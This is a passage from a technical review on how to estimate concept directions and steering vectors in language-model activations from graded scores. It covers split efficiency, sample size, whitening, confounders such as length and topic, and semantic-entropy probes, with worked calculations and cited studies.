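h = a + yb + r,

where r is noise with covariance W that doesn't depend on y. Cuts then differ only in how noisy their estimate of b is. Let y be normally distributed with variance 1, and compare the top share p of the examples with the bottom share p. Write z for the upper cut point and φ for the normal density.

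1. The average score in the top group is φ(z)/p, so the two groups' average scores are 2φ(z)/p apart.
2. Each group has np examples, so the noise in the difference of means has covariance 2W/(np).
3. Dividing the difference of means by the gap in scores gives an estimate of b. Its noise has covariance W/n times p/(2φ(z)²).

Regressing the activation on every grade gives the direction of the covariance vector, with noise W/n. The efficiency of the two-group comparison relative to this regression is therefore 2φ(z)²/p. For a median split this is 64%, so 1,000 examples split at the median give about the same precision as 640 examples with their grades. Comparing the top and bottom thirds raises the efficiency to 79%, and comparing the top and bottom 27% raises it to its maximum of 81%.

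Gelman and Park (2009) worked out these efficiencies in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*. They recommend putting a quarter to a third of the data in each of the high-scoring and low-scoring groups. The loss of efficiency depends on how the scores are distributed. For evenly spread scores, a median split has an efficiency of 75% and the best pair of tails has 89%. For the long-tailed Laplace distribution, the figures are 49% and 74%.

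For a single threshold, the efficiency is simply the squared correlation between the score and the two-valued label, whatever the distribution of scores. A researcher can compute this before recording any activations. Suppose a judge gives each rating from 1 to 5 equally often. Putting ratings of 3 and above in the high group has an efficiency of 75%. Dropping the 3s and comparing 4 and 5 with 1 and 2 has an efficiency of 90%, while comparing only the 5s with the 1s has 80%. Gelman and Park lean towards comparing only the extremes when there are five levels, but here that wastes more data than dropping only the 3s.

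In *Gary McClelland agrees with me*, Gelman (2015) published McClelland's objection to the calculation, which is that the residual variance differs between the two methods because it depends on how well each one fits. This matters little for a concept direction. Differences in score within a group add scatter to the activations only along b, so they change the length of the difference of means but not its direction. McClelland also suggests fitting the regression and then reporting the predicted difference between the high and low groups. Multiplying the fitted slope b by the gap between the groups' average scores also gives a steering vector a natural length without a cut.

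### When extreme examples are worth more

The efficiencies above are for a fixed pool of scored examples. If the number of activations is fixed instead, the comparison reverses, because an example with an extreme score gives more information about the slope than one near the middle. The two tails contain a share 2p of the pool, so each example in them gives as much information as φ(z)²/p² randomly chosen graded examples. This ratio is about 1.5 when each tail holds 27% of the pool and about 3 when each holds 10%.

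Researchers can do better still by selecting the tails and then using the grades within them. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) gives a formula for the gain in statistical power from selecting extremes. The square of this gain is 1 + zφ(z)/p, the variance of the scores in the selected tails. The table compares the value of examples from the tails, with and without their grades, to that of graded examples from the whole pool.

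| Share in each tail | Share of the pool's value, two groups | Share of the pool's value, with grades | Value per example kept, two groups | Value per example kept, with grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 100% | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 33% | 79% | 98% | 1.19 | 1.47 |
| 27% | 81% | 95% | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 62% | 65% | 3.08 | 3.25 |

Keeping the texts in the outer 27% at each end, along with their grades, therefore loses almost nothing and requires processing only 54% of the texts. Most of the loss from comparing tails comes from ignoring the grades within them, not from dropping the middle.

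Whether to select extremes depends on which resource is scarce. Preacher and colleagues stress that measuring everyone and then discarding the middle does not increase power. Researchers using semantic entropy are usually in this position, because the score takes far more compute than the activation, so they should use all the scores they have computed.

The entropy of the next-token distribution needs no separate labelling, because it can be computed from the model's output at every token. But storing activations from all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for a million tokens takes about 260 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Keeping only the top and bottom 10% of tokens by entropy takes a fifth of that space and preserves 65% of the information about the slope, whereas keeping a random fifth of the tokens preserves 20%.

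Brain imaging has the same problem, at greater expense. de Haas (2018), in *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, simulated a study that gives 180 people a behavioural test and scans only the 15 highest and 15 lowest scorers. This design detected a moderate correlation about as reliably as scanning 100 random people. The extra testing cost €1,200, compared with €22,680 for the extra scans. A similar design could work for harmfulness. A cheap judge would score many answers, and careful human raters would grade only the highest and lowest scoring ones.

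The gain from selecting extreme examples depends on the linear relationship continuing into the tails. If it bends there, selecting the tails gives a different direction, and more examples only make the estimate of that direction more precise. de Haas also warns that extreme groups can hide a curve, and samples evenly across the range when the aim is to tell curves from lines. For normally distributed scores, each example in an even sample between −2 and 2 standard deviations is still worth 1.33 random examples. *Using the extreme groups strategy when measures are not normally distributed* finds that the best fraction of examples to keep is about the same for every distribution tested except the uniform one.

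Selecting extremes also makes a concept look easier to detect than it is. Preacher (2015) notes that this selection leaves the regression slope unbiased but inflates correlations and R². A probe's accuracy on the tails is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on ordinary examples.

### How far the estimate is from the true direction

The number of examples needed also depends on how much activations vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. Take n examples in two equal classes, with a true difference of means Δ and the same covariance B within each class. The estimated difference is Δ plus noise with covariance 4B/n. The expected squared length of this noise is 4tr(B)/n, where the trace tr(B) is the sum of the variances of the d coordinates. If the noise is spread over many dimensions, almost all of it is perpendicular to Δ, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

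cos² ≈ ‖Δ‖² / (‖Δ‖² + 4tr(B)/n)

for the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions.

Suppose tr(B) is 25 times ‖Δ‖². The cosine is 0.71 (45 degrees) with 100 examples and 0.95 (18 degrees) with 900, and reaching 0.99 takes about 4,900. The dimension d doesn't appear in the formula, so adding coordinates that barely vary barely changes the cosine.

The formula also shows how many degrees splitting the grades into two classes adds to the angle. If the two classes came from a median split of normal scores, using the grades instead would reduce the angle from 45 to 39 degrees with 100 examples, and from 18 to 15 degrees with 900. This helps, but whitening or using a different token position can easily change the vector's direction by more.

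Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested whether the ratio in this formula predicts steering. They divide ‖Δ‖² by the sum of the two classes' traces, which gives 0.02 in the example above. In synthetic data with a known concept direction, this signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions, which is close to what the formula implies when n is fixed. Their results on six language models and 38 datasets are more informative. Within each model, the ratio's correlation with how strongly the vector steered was between 0.69 and 0.82. A high ratio could improve steering because the estimate is more precise, or because the model represents the concept more cleanly. Varying n within each dataset would help separate these explanations.

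Researchers who use the formula on their own data need to correct for noise in the estimated length. The squared length of the estimated difference is on average ‖Δ‖² + 4tr(B)/n, which is twice the true value in the example with n = 100. Subtracting 4tr(B)/n removes the bias. Researchers can also estimate the accuracy of the direction by computing a vector from each of two random halves of the data. If the two vectors have a cosine of s, the squared cosine between the full-data vector and the true direction is about 2s/(1 + s). For example, s = 0.80 implies a cosine of about 0.94 between the full-data vector and the true direction.

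### Measured convergence

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how quickly differences of means converge in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For each of 36 behaviours, the study computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations at layer 13. It then drew 25 random subsets of each size, from 15 to 150 pairs, and compared their vectors with the reference. For most behaviours, the average cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

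These cosines slightly overestimate agreement with the true direction, because each subset is part of the 500 pairs used to compute the reference vector. Multiplying them by the reference vector's own cosine with the true direction corrects for this. If 100 pairs give a measured cosine of 0.90, the noise formula gives cosines with the true direction of about 0.97 for the reference and 0.87 for the subset. So a few hundred pairs are enough for a fairly accurate vector, at least for multiple-choice questions with the answers filled in. The behaviours that were easier to steer also converged faster.

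*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors from 5 to 30 samples varied widely, while vectors from 200 to 500 samples had cosines above 0.99 with each other. The convergence figures above suggest that vectors from two separate sets of 500 pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.95 for a typical behaviour, so the paper's draws probably shared many examples.

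More data also can't show which prompts to use, and a precise estimate can still be specific to one prompt format. Braun and colleagues trained vectors on the same samples with seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or worked examples. The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, although the vectors steered about equally well on average.

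Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which are classifier-based directions. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proves that their variance falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random counterexamples. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this for images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, using logistic regression, support vector machines and the difference of means. The difference of means was the most stable for a given amount of computing time.

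This result covers only part of the error, because Wenkmann and Garreau keep the examples of the concept fixed. A typical concept in their main image collection has about 50 examples. If tr(B) is again 25 times ‖Δ‖², those 50 examples limit the cosine with the true direction to 0.82, however many random pictures one adds.

The conclusion drawn from a vector can vary even when the vector itself is stable. The usual test measures the share of pictures for which a step along the vector raises the network's output for a class. In most settings, the variance of this share stopped falling as N grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to pictures whose output hardly responds to the concept, so a tiny change in the vector flips the sign of the response. They recommend using one large set of random examples to estimate a direction, but averaging over several smaller sets for this test.

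### Why whitening needs more data

Whitening makes the noise formula much less favourable. Even if we knew the within-class covariance B exactly, whitening would give every direction a variance of 1, so the trace would become d. The squared cosine in whitened coordinates is then about

D² / (D² + 4d/n),

where D is the distance between the class means after whitening. Take d = 4,096 and D = 2, for which the best possible classifier makes 16% errors. With 900 examples the cosine is 0.42 and the error rate is 34%. A cosine of 0.95 would take about 38,000 examples, whereas the unwhitened vector in the earlier example needed about 900. Whitening weights up the directions with little variance, and the difference of means contains noise in all of them.

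In practice, we also have to estimate the covariance matrix. The estimate has no inverse when the number of examples n is at most the number of dimensions d, and it is still unreliable when n is well above d. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and n is twice d, the estimated variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting the matrix then gives some directions 34 times the weight of others by chance alone.

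A pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only within the span of the examples, doesn't solve the problem. *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (Girard, 2009) proves a lower bound on the resulting error for normally distributed classes. With 400 examples, 4,096 dimensions and D = 1, the classifier's error rate is at least 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of 31%. The bound is almost the same when the covariance is known, because the class means are still noisy. *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022) recounts Bickel and Levina's 2004 proof that Fisher's discriminant approaches random guessing as d/n grows without limit. Dividing each coordinate by its own variance and ignoring correlations does better.

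Whitening therefore needs either a penalty or an assumption about the structure of the data. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derive the best ridge penalty when n and d are both large and every coordinate has a small, independent random effect on the score. If the noise in the score has variance 1 and the true weights have an expected squared length of α², the best penalty for prediction is

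λ = d/(nα²).

With ten times as many examples, the best penalty is therefore a tenth as large, so the best ridge direction moves away from the covariance vector as the data grow. Two studies that both tune λ perfectly can report different directions only because one had more examples.

Dobriban and Wager also prove a trade-off between predicting scores and recovering the weights. When n = d, the prediction error multiplied by the expected squared error of the weights is at least α². The prediction error can't fall below the noise variance of 1. If correlations among the activations bring it close to 1, the error in the weights must be at least about α², which is no better than guessing zero for every weight. A ridge probe can therefore predict new scores almost as well as the noise allows and still estimate the true weights poorly. The result depends on the random-effects assumption, and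 recovery is easier if the score depends mainly on directions in which activations vary a lot.

### Several directions and curved scores

Sliced inverse regression (SIR) also whitens and has a similar limit. Lin, Zhao and Liu (2015), in *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions*, prove that, under mild conditions, SIR recovers the central subspace as n and d grow if d/n tends to zero. If d/n converges to a positive value, the expected angle between the estimated and true directions stays above zero, even with a single direction and uncorrelated normal activations.

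The covariance vector shares this weakness with slicing. Lin and colleagues illustrate their result with a score equal to one coordinate plus noise of the same variance. In that example, the covariance vector is about 24 degrees from the true direction when n is ten times d, and about 55 degrees when n equals d.

Their remedy is to assume that only a few coordinates matter. One selects the coordinates whose slice means vary most, then runs SIR on those alone. There is little reason to expect a language model to represent a concept in only a few of the original coordinates, so the assumption may be more plausible after a change to other coordinates, such as principal components. But that step could lose a direction with little variance.

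Each additional direction makes the problem harder. *On the optimality of sliced inverse regression in high dimensions* (2017) finds that the unavoidable error in estimating k directions is of order kd/n when the signal strength is bounded. But *On the Structural Dimension of Sliced Inverse Regression* (2023) shows that the signal strength of the weakest direction tends to fall exponentially as k grows, so a researcher with enough data for one direction may have far too little for three.

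The number of examples needed to estimate a single direction depends on the function that links the projection t = β·h to the score. Wei, Damian and Lee (2026) summarise the theory for uncorrelated normal inputs in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*. If the score always rises with t, the number needed is proportional to d. For other functions, it depends on the information exponent k, which is the degree of the first Hermite polynomial with a non-zero coefficient in the function's expansion. The best methods that work from correlations with the score need about d examples when k is 1 or 2, and about d^(k/2) when k is larger.

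If the score has a non-zero covariance with t, then k = 1. The entropy of a yes-or-no belief is an even function of t and has k = 2, so a suitable method could find the belief axis with a number of examples proportional to d, far fewer than the d² in the theorem on kernel regression. A few hundred prompts, a common number for recursive feature machines, would still be too few if activations varied in all 4,096 dimensions.

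In unusual cases, cutting the scores can reduce the number of examples needed. The function t³ − 3t has k = 3, so the number needed grows as d^1.5 with the raw scores. Cutting the scores at zero produces a label that does covary with t, so the number grows only in proportion to d. Wei and colleagues cite several methods that transform the scores for this reason. Cutting has no such benefit when the score rises steadily with the projection.

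### Errors in the score

Suppose the recorded score is y + e, where the error e is independent of the activation and of the true score. Then

Cov(h, y + e) = Cov(h, y),

so the covariance vector stays the same. The errors don't affect Σ either, so the least-squares direction is also unchanged. Errors that vary with an answer's length or topic are another matter, because they can turn the vector.

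Independent errors in the recorded scores make the estimate noisier. Reliability is the share of the recorded score's variance that comes from the true score. If the activation depends linearly on the score, a reliability of 0.7 means a researcher needs 1.43 times as many examples (1/0.7) for the same precision. In de Haas's brain studies, both the test and the scan are noisy, and reliabilities of 0.7 for both raise the required sample from 97 people to 201. A language model's activation for a fixed text has no measurement error of this kind.

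For two-valued labels, the equivalent problem is flipped labels. If a share q of the labels in each of two equal classes is wrong at random, the difference of means is multiplied by 1 − 2q but keeps its direction. If 10% of the labels are flipped, a researcher needs about 1.6 times as many examples, and if 20% are flipped, about 2.8 times as many.

Graded labels have another advantage when the average activation follows a curve as the score rises. Independent label errors still leave the covariance vector unchanged, because the equation above doesn't assume a straight line. But if the labels are split at a threshold, the errors move some examples into the other group. This changes the mix of true scores in each group, which can change the direction of the difference of means when the relationship is curved.

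Rating more texts once is usually better than rating fewer texts several times. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, 1,000 texts rated once are as informative as 500 perfectly rated texts. Rating 500 texts twice is equivalent to 333 perfectly rated texts, and rating 200 texts five times is equivalent to 167. Repeated ratings make sense only when suitable texts are scarce or each text needs an accurate score. Semantic entropy is an exception because one answer gives no information about disagreement. Two answers show only whether they agree, but the average of this yes-or-no label is the probability that two answers differ, which is itself a graded measure of uncertainty.

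## Confounded labels and how to correct for them

A confounder is a property, such as topic or length, that varies with the score and also changes the activations. Unlike independent errors in the score, a confounder changes the fitted direction, and adding more examples doesn't correct this.

Researchers who write pairs of texts can keep topic and length the same within each pair, but if they collect and score a model's answers instead, the scores may correlate with these and other properties. For example, an answer's total entropy tends to grow with length because it is the sum of the token entropies, and harmful answers cluster in topics such as weapons and drugs. Models also tend to state low confidence on hard questions, so a "confidence direction" may partly track features of hard questions, such as rare names, or whether the answer is correct.

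A confound can predict the labels better than a probe does. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) uses probes on sentence embeddings to estimate how many propositions a text contains. Token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference counts, higher than two of the three probes. The probes had still learned something besides length, since their correlations were 0.40 to 0.49 with token count held fixed, while those of established rule-based counters fell to zero or below.

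The judge can introduce a confounder too. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) uses token entropies to estimate how a language-model judge would rate answers. Longer answers tend to get higher ratings under the judge's prompt, and the best entropy features add up over tokens, so both the ratings and the features grow with length. Adding length as an input raised the estimator's correlation with the ratings by at most 0.05. The paper concludes that the entropy features already contain the relevant information about length. If so, this comparison can't show how much of the features' success comes from length.

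### A model with one confounder

Suppose

h = y·a + u·b + e,

where a is the concept's direction and b the confounder's. Both have length one, and they are perpendicular. The score y and the confounder u have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the noise e has variance σ² in every direction and is independent of both. Then

c = a + ρb.

With ρ = 0.5, the covariance vector lies 27 degrees from a. If the average of u rises linearly with y, every difference of means has the same error, no matter where one splits the scores.

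For least squares, Σ has 1 + σ² on its diagonal and ρ in the other two places of the plane that a and b span. Multiplying c by the inverse gives a vector in the direction

(1 + σ² − ρ²)a + ρσ²b.

With ρ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, this is 1.75a + 0.5b, which is 16 degrees from a. As the noise goes to zero, the second term vanishes and least squares becomes exact. Least squares weights a·h while holding b·h fixed. Because b·h measures u, this amounts to comparing texts with the same u. Noise makes b·h a poor measure of u, so some of the confounding remains. A ridge penalty λ has the same effect as adding λ to the noise variance, so λ = 1 increases the error from 16 to 20 degrees.

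Whitening therefore helps here, although it turned the vector away from the pattern in the earlier example with correlated noise. You can't tell which case applies from activations and scores alone. The same Σ and c would arise if the concept's direction were a + 0.5b and the noise were independent of the score, with variance 1 along a and 1.75 along b. The covariance vector would then match the concept's direction exactly, and the least-squares vector would be 11 degrees off.

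The benefit of whitening also depends on a and b being perpendicular. If they are 60 degrees apart and there is no noise, least squares finds a vector perpendicular to b, which is 30 degrees from a. That vector is ideal for a monitor because the confounder doesn't affect projections onto it, but it is a worse estimate of a than the covariance vector, which is 19 degrees off.

Predictive accuracy is no guide to which vector is closest to a. With perpendicular directions, ρ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the projections explain these shares of the score's variance:

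| Direction | Angle from a | On data like the training data | When y and u are uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| True direction a | 0° | 50% | 50% |
| Least squares | 16° | 53% | 46% |
| Covariance vector | 27° | 52% | 40% |

On data like the training data, the true direction predicts the score worst of the three, because information about the confounder helps predict the score. Cross-validation on such data therefore favours a confounded vector.

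### Tests with correlated concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar and labelled each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They controlled the correlation between two labels by oversampling sentences that combined two chosen values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain. They then trained logistic probes on the activations of two small language models. The probes tracked their concepts equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond that.

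Least squares behaves similarly in the model above when there is little noise. With σ² = 0.1, it is 3 degrees off at ρ = 0.5 and 17 degrees off at ρ = 0.9, where the covariance vector is 42 degrees off.

The sparse shift autoencoders of Joshi and colleagues performed equally well at every correlation up to 1, but worse than the probes until the correlation reached about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions. The autoencoders rely on the assumption that the paired texts they learn from differ in only a few concepts.

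Recovering a concept didn't let the researchers steer it without affecting others. They increased the autoencoder feature most correlated with each concept and measured the changes with probes at the final layer. On average, the effect on the intended concept was 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on unrelated concepts. Raising the correlation in the training data from 0.1 to 0.9 improved this ratio in four of six comparisons, so correlated data can't be the main cause of the side effects. The researchers did not steer along the probes' directions, and all their concepts were categorical.

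In natural photographs, a concept is correlated with many other features. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied 148 kinds of object in an image network. For each kind, they trained a logistic probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second probe, using as positive examples 50 pictures that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing the object. The second probes were trained without any pictures of their objects, but they detected those objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original probes. The two probes' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

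Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the original probes' accuracy comes from spurious features such as grass and roads. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second probe's positive examples are pictures that project far along the first probe's vector, so the second probe partly resembles the first by construction. Even a probe pointing exactly along *a* would produce some false positives because of noise, and a probe trained on those would also point roughly along *a*.

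Their other test is more convincing. They replaced the background of each test picture with a random picture without the object. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for the logistic probe and from 80% to 54% for the difference of means, where guessing gives 50%. For a probe trained to match the object's outline, it fell only from 63% to 59%. The altered pictures look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop. With more training pictures, the logistic probe improved and the difference of means did not. The model predicts this, because the error in the covariance vector doesn't shrink with n, while whitening needs data to estimate Σ.

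### Matched pairs and balancing

Matching works for graded scores as well as for designed pairs. We pair each scored answer with another that has the same value of the confounder but a different score. Within each pair, we subtract one answer's activation and score from the other's. We then average the activation differences, weighted by the score differences. The confounder cancels within each pair, so the average points along a.

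Answers to the same question already form a group. Subtracting the question's average activation and average score before computing c removes differences in topic, difficulty and anything else the question determines, including properties nobody measured. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) similarly computes the correlation between an answer's length and its entropy per token separately for each prompt.

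This approach has three limits:

- It doesn't remove length, which varies among answers to the same question.
- It doesn't work for semantic entropy, because each question has only one score.
- One has to read the activation after the answer has begun, because all answers to a question share the same activation at the end of the prompt.

Pairs can also differ in ways their designer didn't notice. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* that paired examples can still differ systematically in topic, style, formatting or length.

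Balancing makes the confounder's distribution the same at every score. For length, this means sorting the answers into narrow length bins and keeping the same number of answers for each rating within each bin. Rating and length are then almost uncorrelated, and c points in nearly the same direction as a.

Balancing discards data. If the score and the confounder each take two values equally often, balancing keeps half the examples when their correlation is 0.5 and a tenth when it is 0.9. If the data contain no harmless answers about explosives, balancing can't separate harm from that topic at all. Wide bins also leave some correlation between the score and the confounder inside each bin.

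Because a comparison between reasoning traces of matched length is still observational, *U-Space* adds an experiment. The model answers a question with an empty reasoning block. The researchers then insert longer and longer irrelevant counting sequences before the same answer, checking each time that it remains the model's top choice. Some estimates of uncertainty rose with the padding and others fell, depending on how they aggregate. One could test a concept direction v the same way. If v·h drifts as the padding grows, v partly tracks length.

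### Regressing the confounder out

If u is available for every example, one can remove it by regression.

1. Regress the score on u and keep the residual, ỹ. In the model with ρ = 0.5, this is y − 0.5u.
2. Regress each coordinate of the activation on u and keep the residuals, h̃.
3. Compute the direction from h̃ and ỹ.

By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, regressing h̃ on ỹ gives the same coefficients for the score as regressing h on y and u together. In the model, h̃ equals ỹ·a plus noise, so the covariance vector and the least-squares estimate both point along a at any noise level. If the confounder is a set of topics, the first two steps amount to subtracting each topic's average score and average activation.

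Correcting the score alone is enough for the covariance vector, because Cov(h, ỹ) = 0.75a, but not for least squares. The activations still contain u, and least squares uses it to predict the −0.5u in ỹ. The estimated direction is then 14 degrees from a on the opposite side when σ² = 1, and 27 degrees when there is no noise.

*Molecules Meet Language* makes this one-sided correction, but only as a diagnostic. The study trained a network to compress molecules, written as strings of tokens, into 256 numbers. It then regressed 15 chemical properties on the string's length, number of branch tokens, number of ring tokens, and token entropy. Least squares on the network's 256 numbers explained on average 70% of the variance in the raw properties and 57% of the variance in the residuals. For an estimate of fat solubility, for example, the variance explained fell only from 80% to 69%, so the network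 represents information about it beyond those four features.

The vectors for the residuals still overlapped with the vectors for the four string features more than random vectors would. This overlap doesn't show that confounding remains. In the noise-free model, ỹ and u are uncorrelated, but the least-squares vector for ỹ, which is a − 0.5b, has a cosine of −0.45 with the vector for u.

The study fitted its steering vectors to the raw property scores. Starting from 50 molecules, moving along the vector steadily raised the property in the decoded molecules for six properties, including fat solubility and polar surface area. Using the raw scores is defensible if the network represents the string features with little noise, because least squares then discounts those features without a separate correction.

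The study also compared ridge regression with ordinary least squares, but only for prediction. Ridge raised the average share of variance explained by 3 percentage points for raw properties and 6 for residuals. With about 2,500 training molecules per dimension, a penalty should hardly change predictions, so these gains probably come from some other difference between the two fits and are weak evidence about which vector steers better.

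Regressing out a confounder removes only part of its effect if the confounder is measured poorly. If the recorded u has a reliability of 0.7, the corrected covariance vector is still 10 degrees off. A linear correction also leaves part of the effect in place if the effect is nonlinear, as when the activation depends on the logarithm of length. Finally, if the score and the confounder are strongly correlated, the correction removes most of the score's variance. At ρ = 0.9, only 19% remains, so the estimate needs about five times as many examples for the same precision.

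### Projecting out a confounder direction

One can also estimate a direction b̂ for the confounder and remove it from the fitted vector:

v′ = v − (b̂·v)b̂.

This doesn't require knowing u for the scored examples, because b̂ can come from other texts. If b̂ equals b, applying the formula to the covariance vector gives a exactly.

But estimating b̂ from the same confounded data gives the direction of Cov(h, u) = 0.5a + b, which contains part of the concept. Removing this direction from c leaves a vector 27 degrees from a on the side away from b, so the correction only reverses the error. It is better to estimate b̂ from texts in which the concept doesn't vary, such as harmless texts of different lengths. If a and b are not perpendicular, removing even a perfect b̂ also removes part of the concept.

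Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried this with the vectors they trained on false positives. After they removed the false-positive vector for cars from the ordinary car vector, roads and vegetation became less prominent in images generated to match the resulting vector. They present this as a direction for future research.

Xenos and colleagues remove confounders without naming them, by using other concepts for comparison.

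1. Average the activations of each concept's texts, and let μ be the mean of these averages. Let δ be the target concept's average minus μ.
2. For each concept, compute the matrix S, the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over its texts.
3. From the target's S, subtract r times the average S of the other concepts, and take the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
4. Project δ onto the space that these eigenvectors span.

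The method tends to keep a direction if the target concept's activations vary more along it than the other concepts' activations do. Topic usually varies within every concept, so the projection removes it.

To test this, they planted a confounder in the data for ten AxBench concepts. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from one topic. With the skewed set, the steering score of the unprojected vector δ fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine with the topic direction reached 0.85. The projected vector scored 0.543, 88% of its score with the natural mix, and its cosine with the topic direction was 0.07. Removing the known topic direction from δ gave a steering score of 0.583.

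The projected vector also beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench with Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the difference of means and 1.03 for prompting. Part of the gain comes from tuning k and r separately for each concept, whereas the difference of means has only a steering strength to tune. With the same k and r for every concept, the projected vector scored 0.70.

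Removing confounders may not explain the whole improvement. In 5 of the 21 combinations of emotion and model, cross-validation selected r = 0, so the method subtracted nothing for the other concepts and only kept the directions in which the target's own activations were largest.

The method fails if the confounder varies mainly within the target concept, because the confounder then looks like part of the concept. The method also needs classes, so it can't be applied directly to graded scores. One could replace δ with the covariance vector and use unrelated texts for comparison, but if harmfulness also varied among those texts, the projection might remove harmfulness itself.

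### Using several environments

Data from different sources can reveal a confounder that nobody has measured. Suppose harm and length have a correlation of 0.5 in emails and 0.1 in forum posts, with the same variances and the same a and b in both. The two covariance vectors are

c₁ = a + 0.5b and c₂ = a + 0.1b.

The difference between the two vectors is 0.4b, which gives the confounder's direction without length labels. Projecting this direction out of either vector leaves a. If the variance of the scores differs between the sources, we first divide each covariance vector by the variance of its scores.

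The method provides no information if the correlation is the same in every source, and it gives a wrong answer if the concept itself has a different direction in emails than in posts. The difference is also much shorter than the two vectors, so sampling noise affects it more. Comparing the vectors is still a useful check, because with enough data a gap like the 21 degrees here shows that a confounder is present or that the concept's direction varies. Mueller and colleagues cite several theoretical results on recovering the underlying factors in data from multiple environments.

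### When the other property is a consequence

All these corrections assume that the other property is not a result of the concept. But harmful answers may be long because usable instructions take space. Suppose one unit more harm adds half a unit of length. The covariance vector is then a + 0.5b, as before, but now it correctly describes everything that changes in the activation when harm increases. Adjusting for length would remove a real part of that change. The data look the same whether harm causes the extra length or is only correlated with it, so the choice to adjust depends on what one knows about how the answers came about.

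A molecule with more heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) generally needs a longer string, and the number of heavy atoms has a rank correlation of 0.98 with string length. The network's representation explained 98% of the variance in the number of heavy atoms before the regression on string features and 66% after it. *Molecules Meet Language* classifies this property as confounded, but much of what the regression removed was the size of the molecule itself. Steering along the uncorrected vector did raise the number of heavy atoms.

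The same problem may arise with uncertainty. *U-Space* finds that the length of a model's reasoning is, on average, a useful signal of uncertainty. If models reason for longer because they are uncertain, adjusting for length removes part of what the uncertainty direction should contain.

Adjusting for a consequence of the label can even create confounding. Suppose harmful detail y and caveats t are independent, and an answer's length is y + t. Detail moves the activation along a, and caveats move it along a perpendicular direction d. Without adjustment, the covariance vector is a. But among answers of the same length, those with more detail must have fewer caveats, so regressing out length gives a vector along a − d, which is 45 degrees from a.

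## Tests with entropy, confidence and harmfulness scores

Most researchers who look for uncertainty or harmfulness directions want a detector or a steering vector, and few set out to compare estimators. Their studies still show how they handle graded labels in practice, and some of their conclusions depend heavily on how they fitted the direction.

### Semantic entropy

Computing semantic entropy requires deciding when two sampled answers mean the same thing. The usual test is whether each answer entails the other. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples five answers to each question and uses a small model trained to recognise entailment. *SEReDeEP* (2025) uses two large general-purpose models and groups two answers only if both models find entailment in both directions. Requiring both models to agree will group fewer answers than using either alone, so the same samples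 can get a higher entropy.

Sampling many answers to measure entropy takes a lot of compute, so *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposed estimating the entropy from the activations of a single answer. The entropies are real numbers, but the method converts them to "high" and "low" and fits a logistic regression. In some of the experiments, the probe uses the activation just before the model starts its answer, to test whether the entropy can already be estimated at that point. *SEReDeEP* uses the same method with a preset threshold, then takes the classifier's probability of "high" as an approximation of the entropy.

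This probability is a poor substitute for the score that the threshold removed. If the threshold is 1 bit, an accurate classifier gives a probability near 1 for questions with entropies of 1.37 and 2.32 bits. A regression on the entropies would be trained to predict the difference between them.

The threshold may reduce precision only slightly if most questions have zero entropy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Cho and colleagues found an average entropy of 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. If one answer in five differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.50 nats (0.72 bits), so the model evidently gave the same answer every time on most questions. Suppose 80% of questions have zero entropy, 10% have 0.72 bits and 10% have 1.37 bits. The squared correlation between the score and the two-valued label is then 0.89 if the threshold is just above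 zero, and 0.76 if it is between the two higher values. A well-placed threshold would therefore waste about a tenth of the examples.

A precisely estimated entropy direction can still be a poor error detector. Cho and colleagues report that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate correct from incorrect answers. The entropy itself separated them with an AUROC of only 0.58, because models often repeat misconceptions confidently. Even a probe that reproduced the entropy perfectly would have done no better, so this result doesn't show how best to fit one. It also doesn't show whether such probes detect uncertainty or instead detect a lean towards one answer, as can happen with yes-or-no questions.

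### Uncertainty directions built from words

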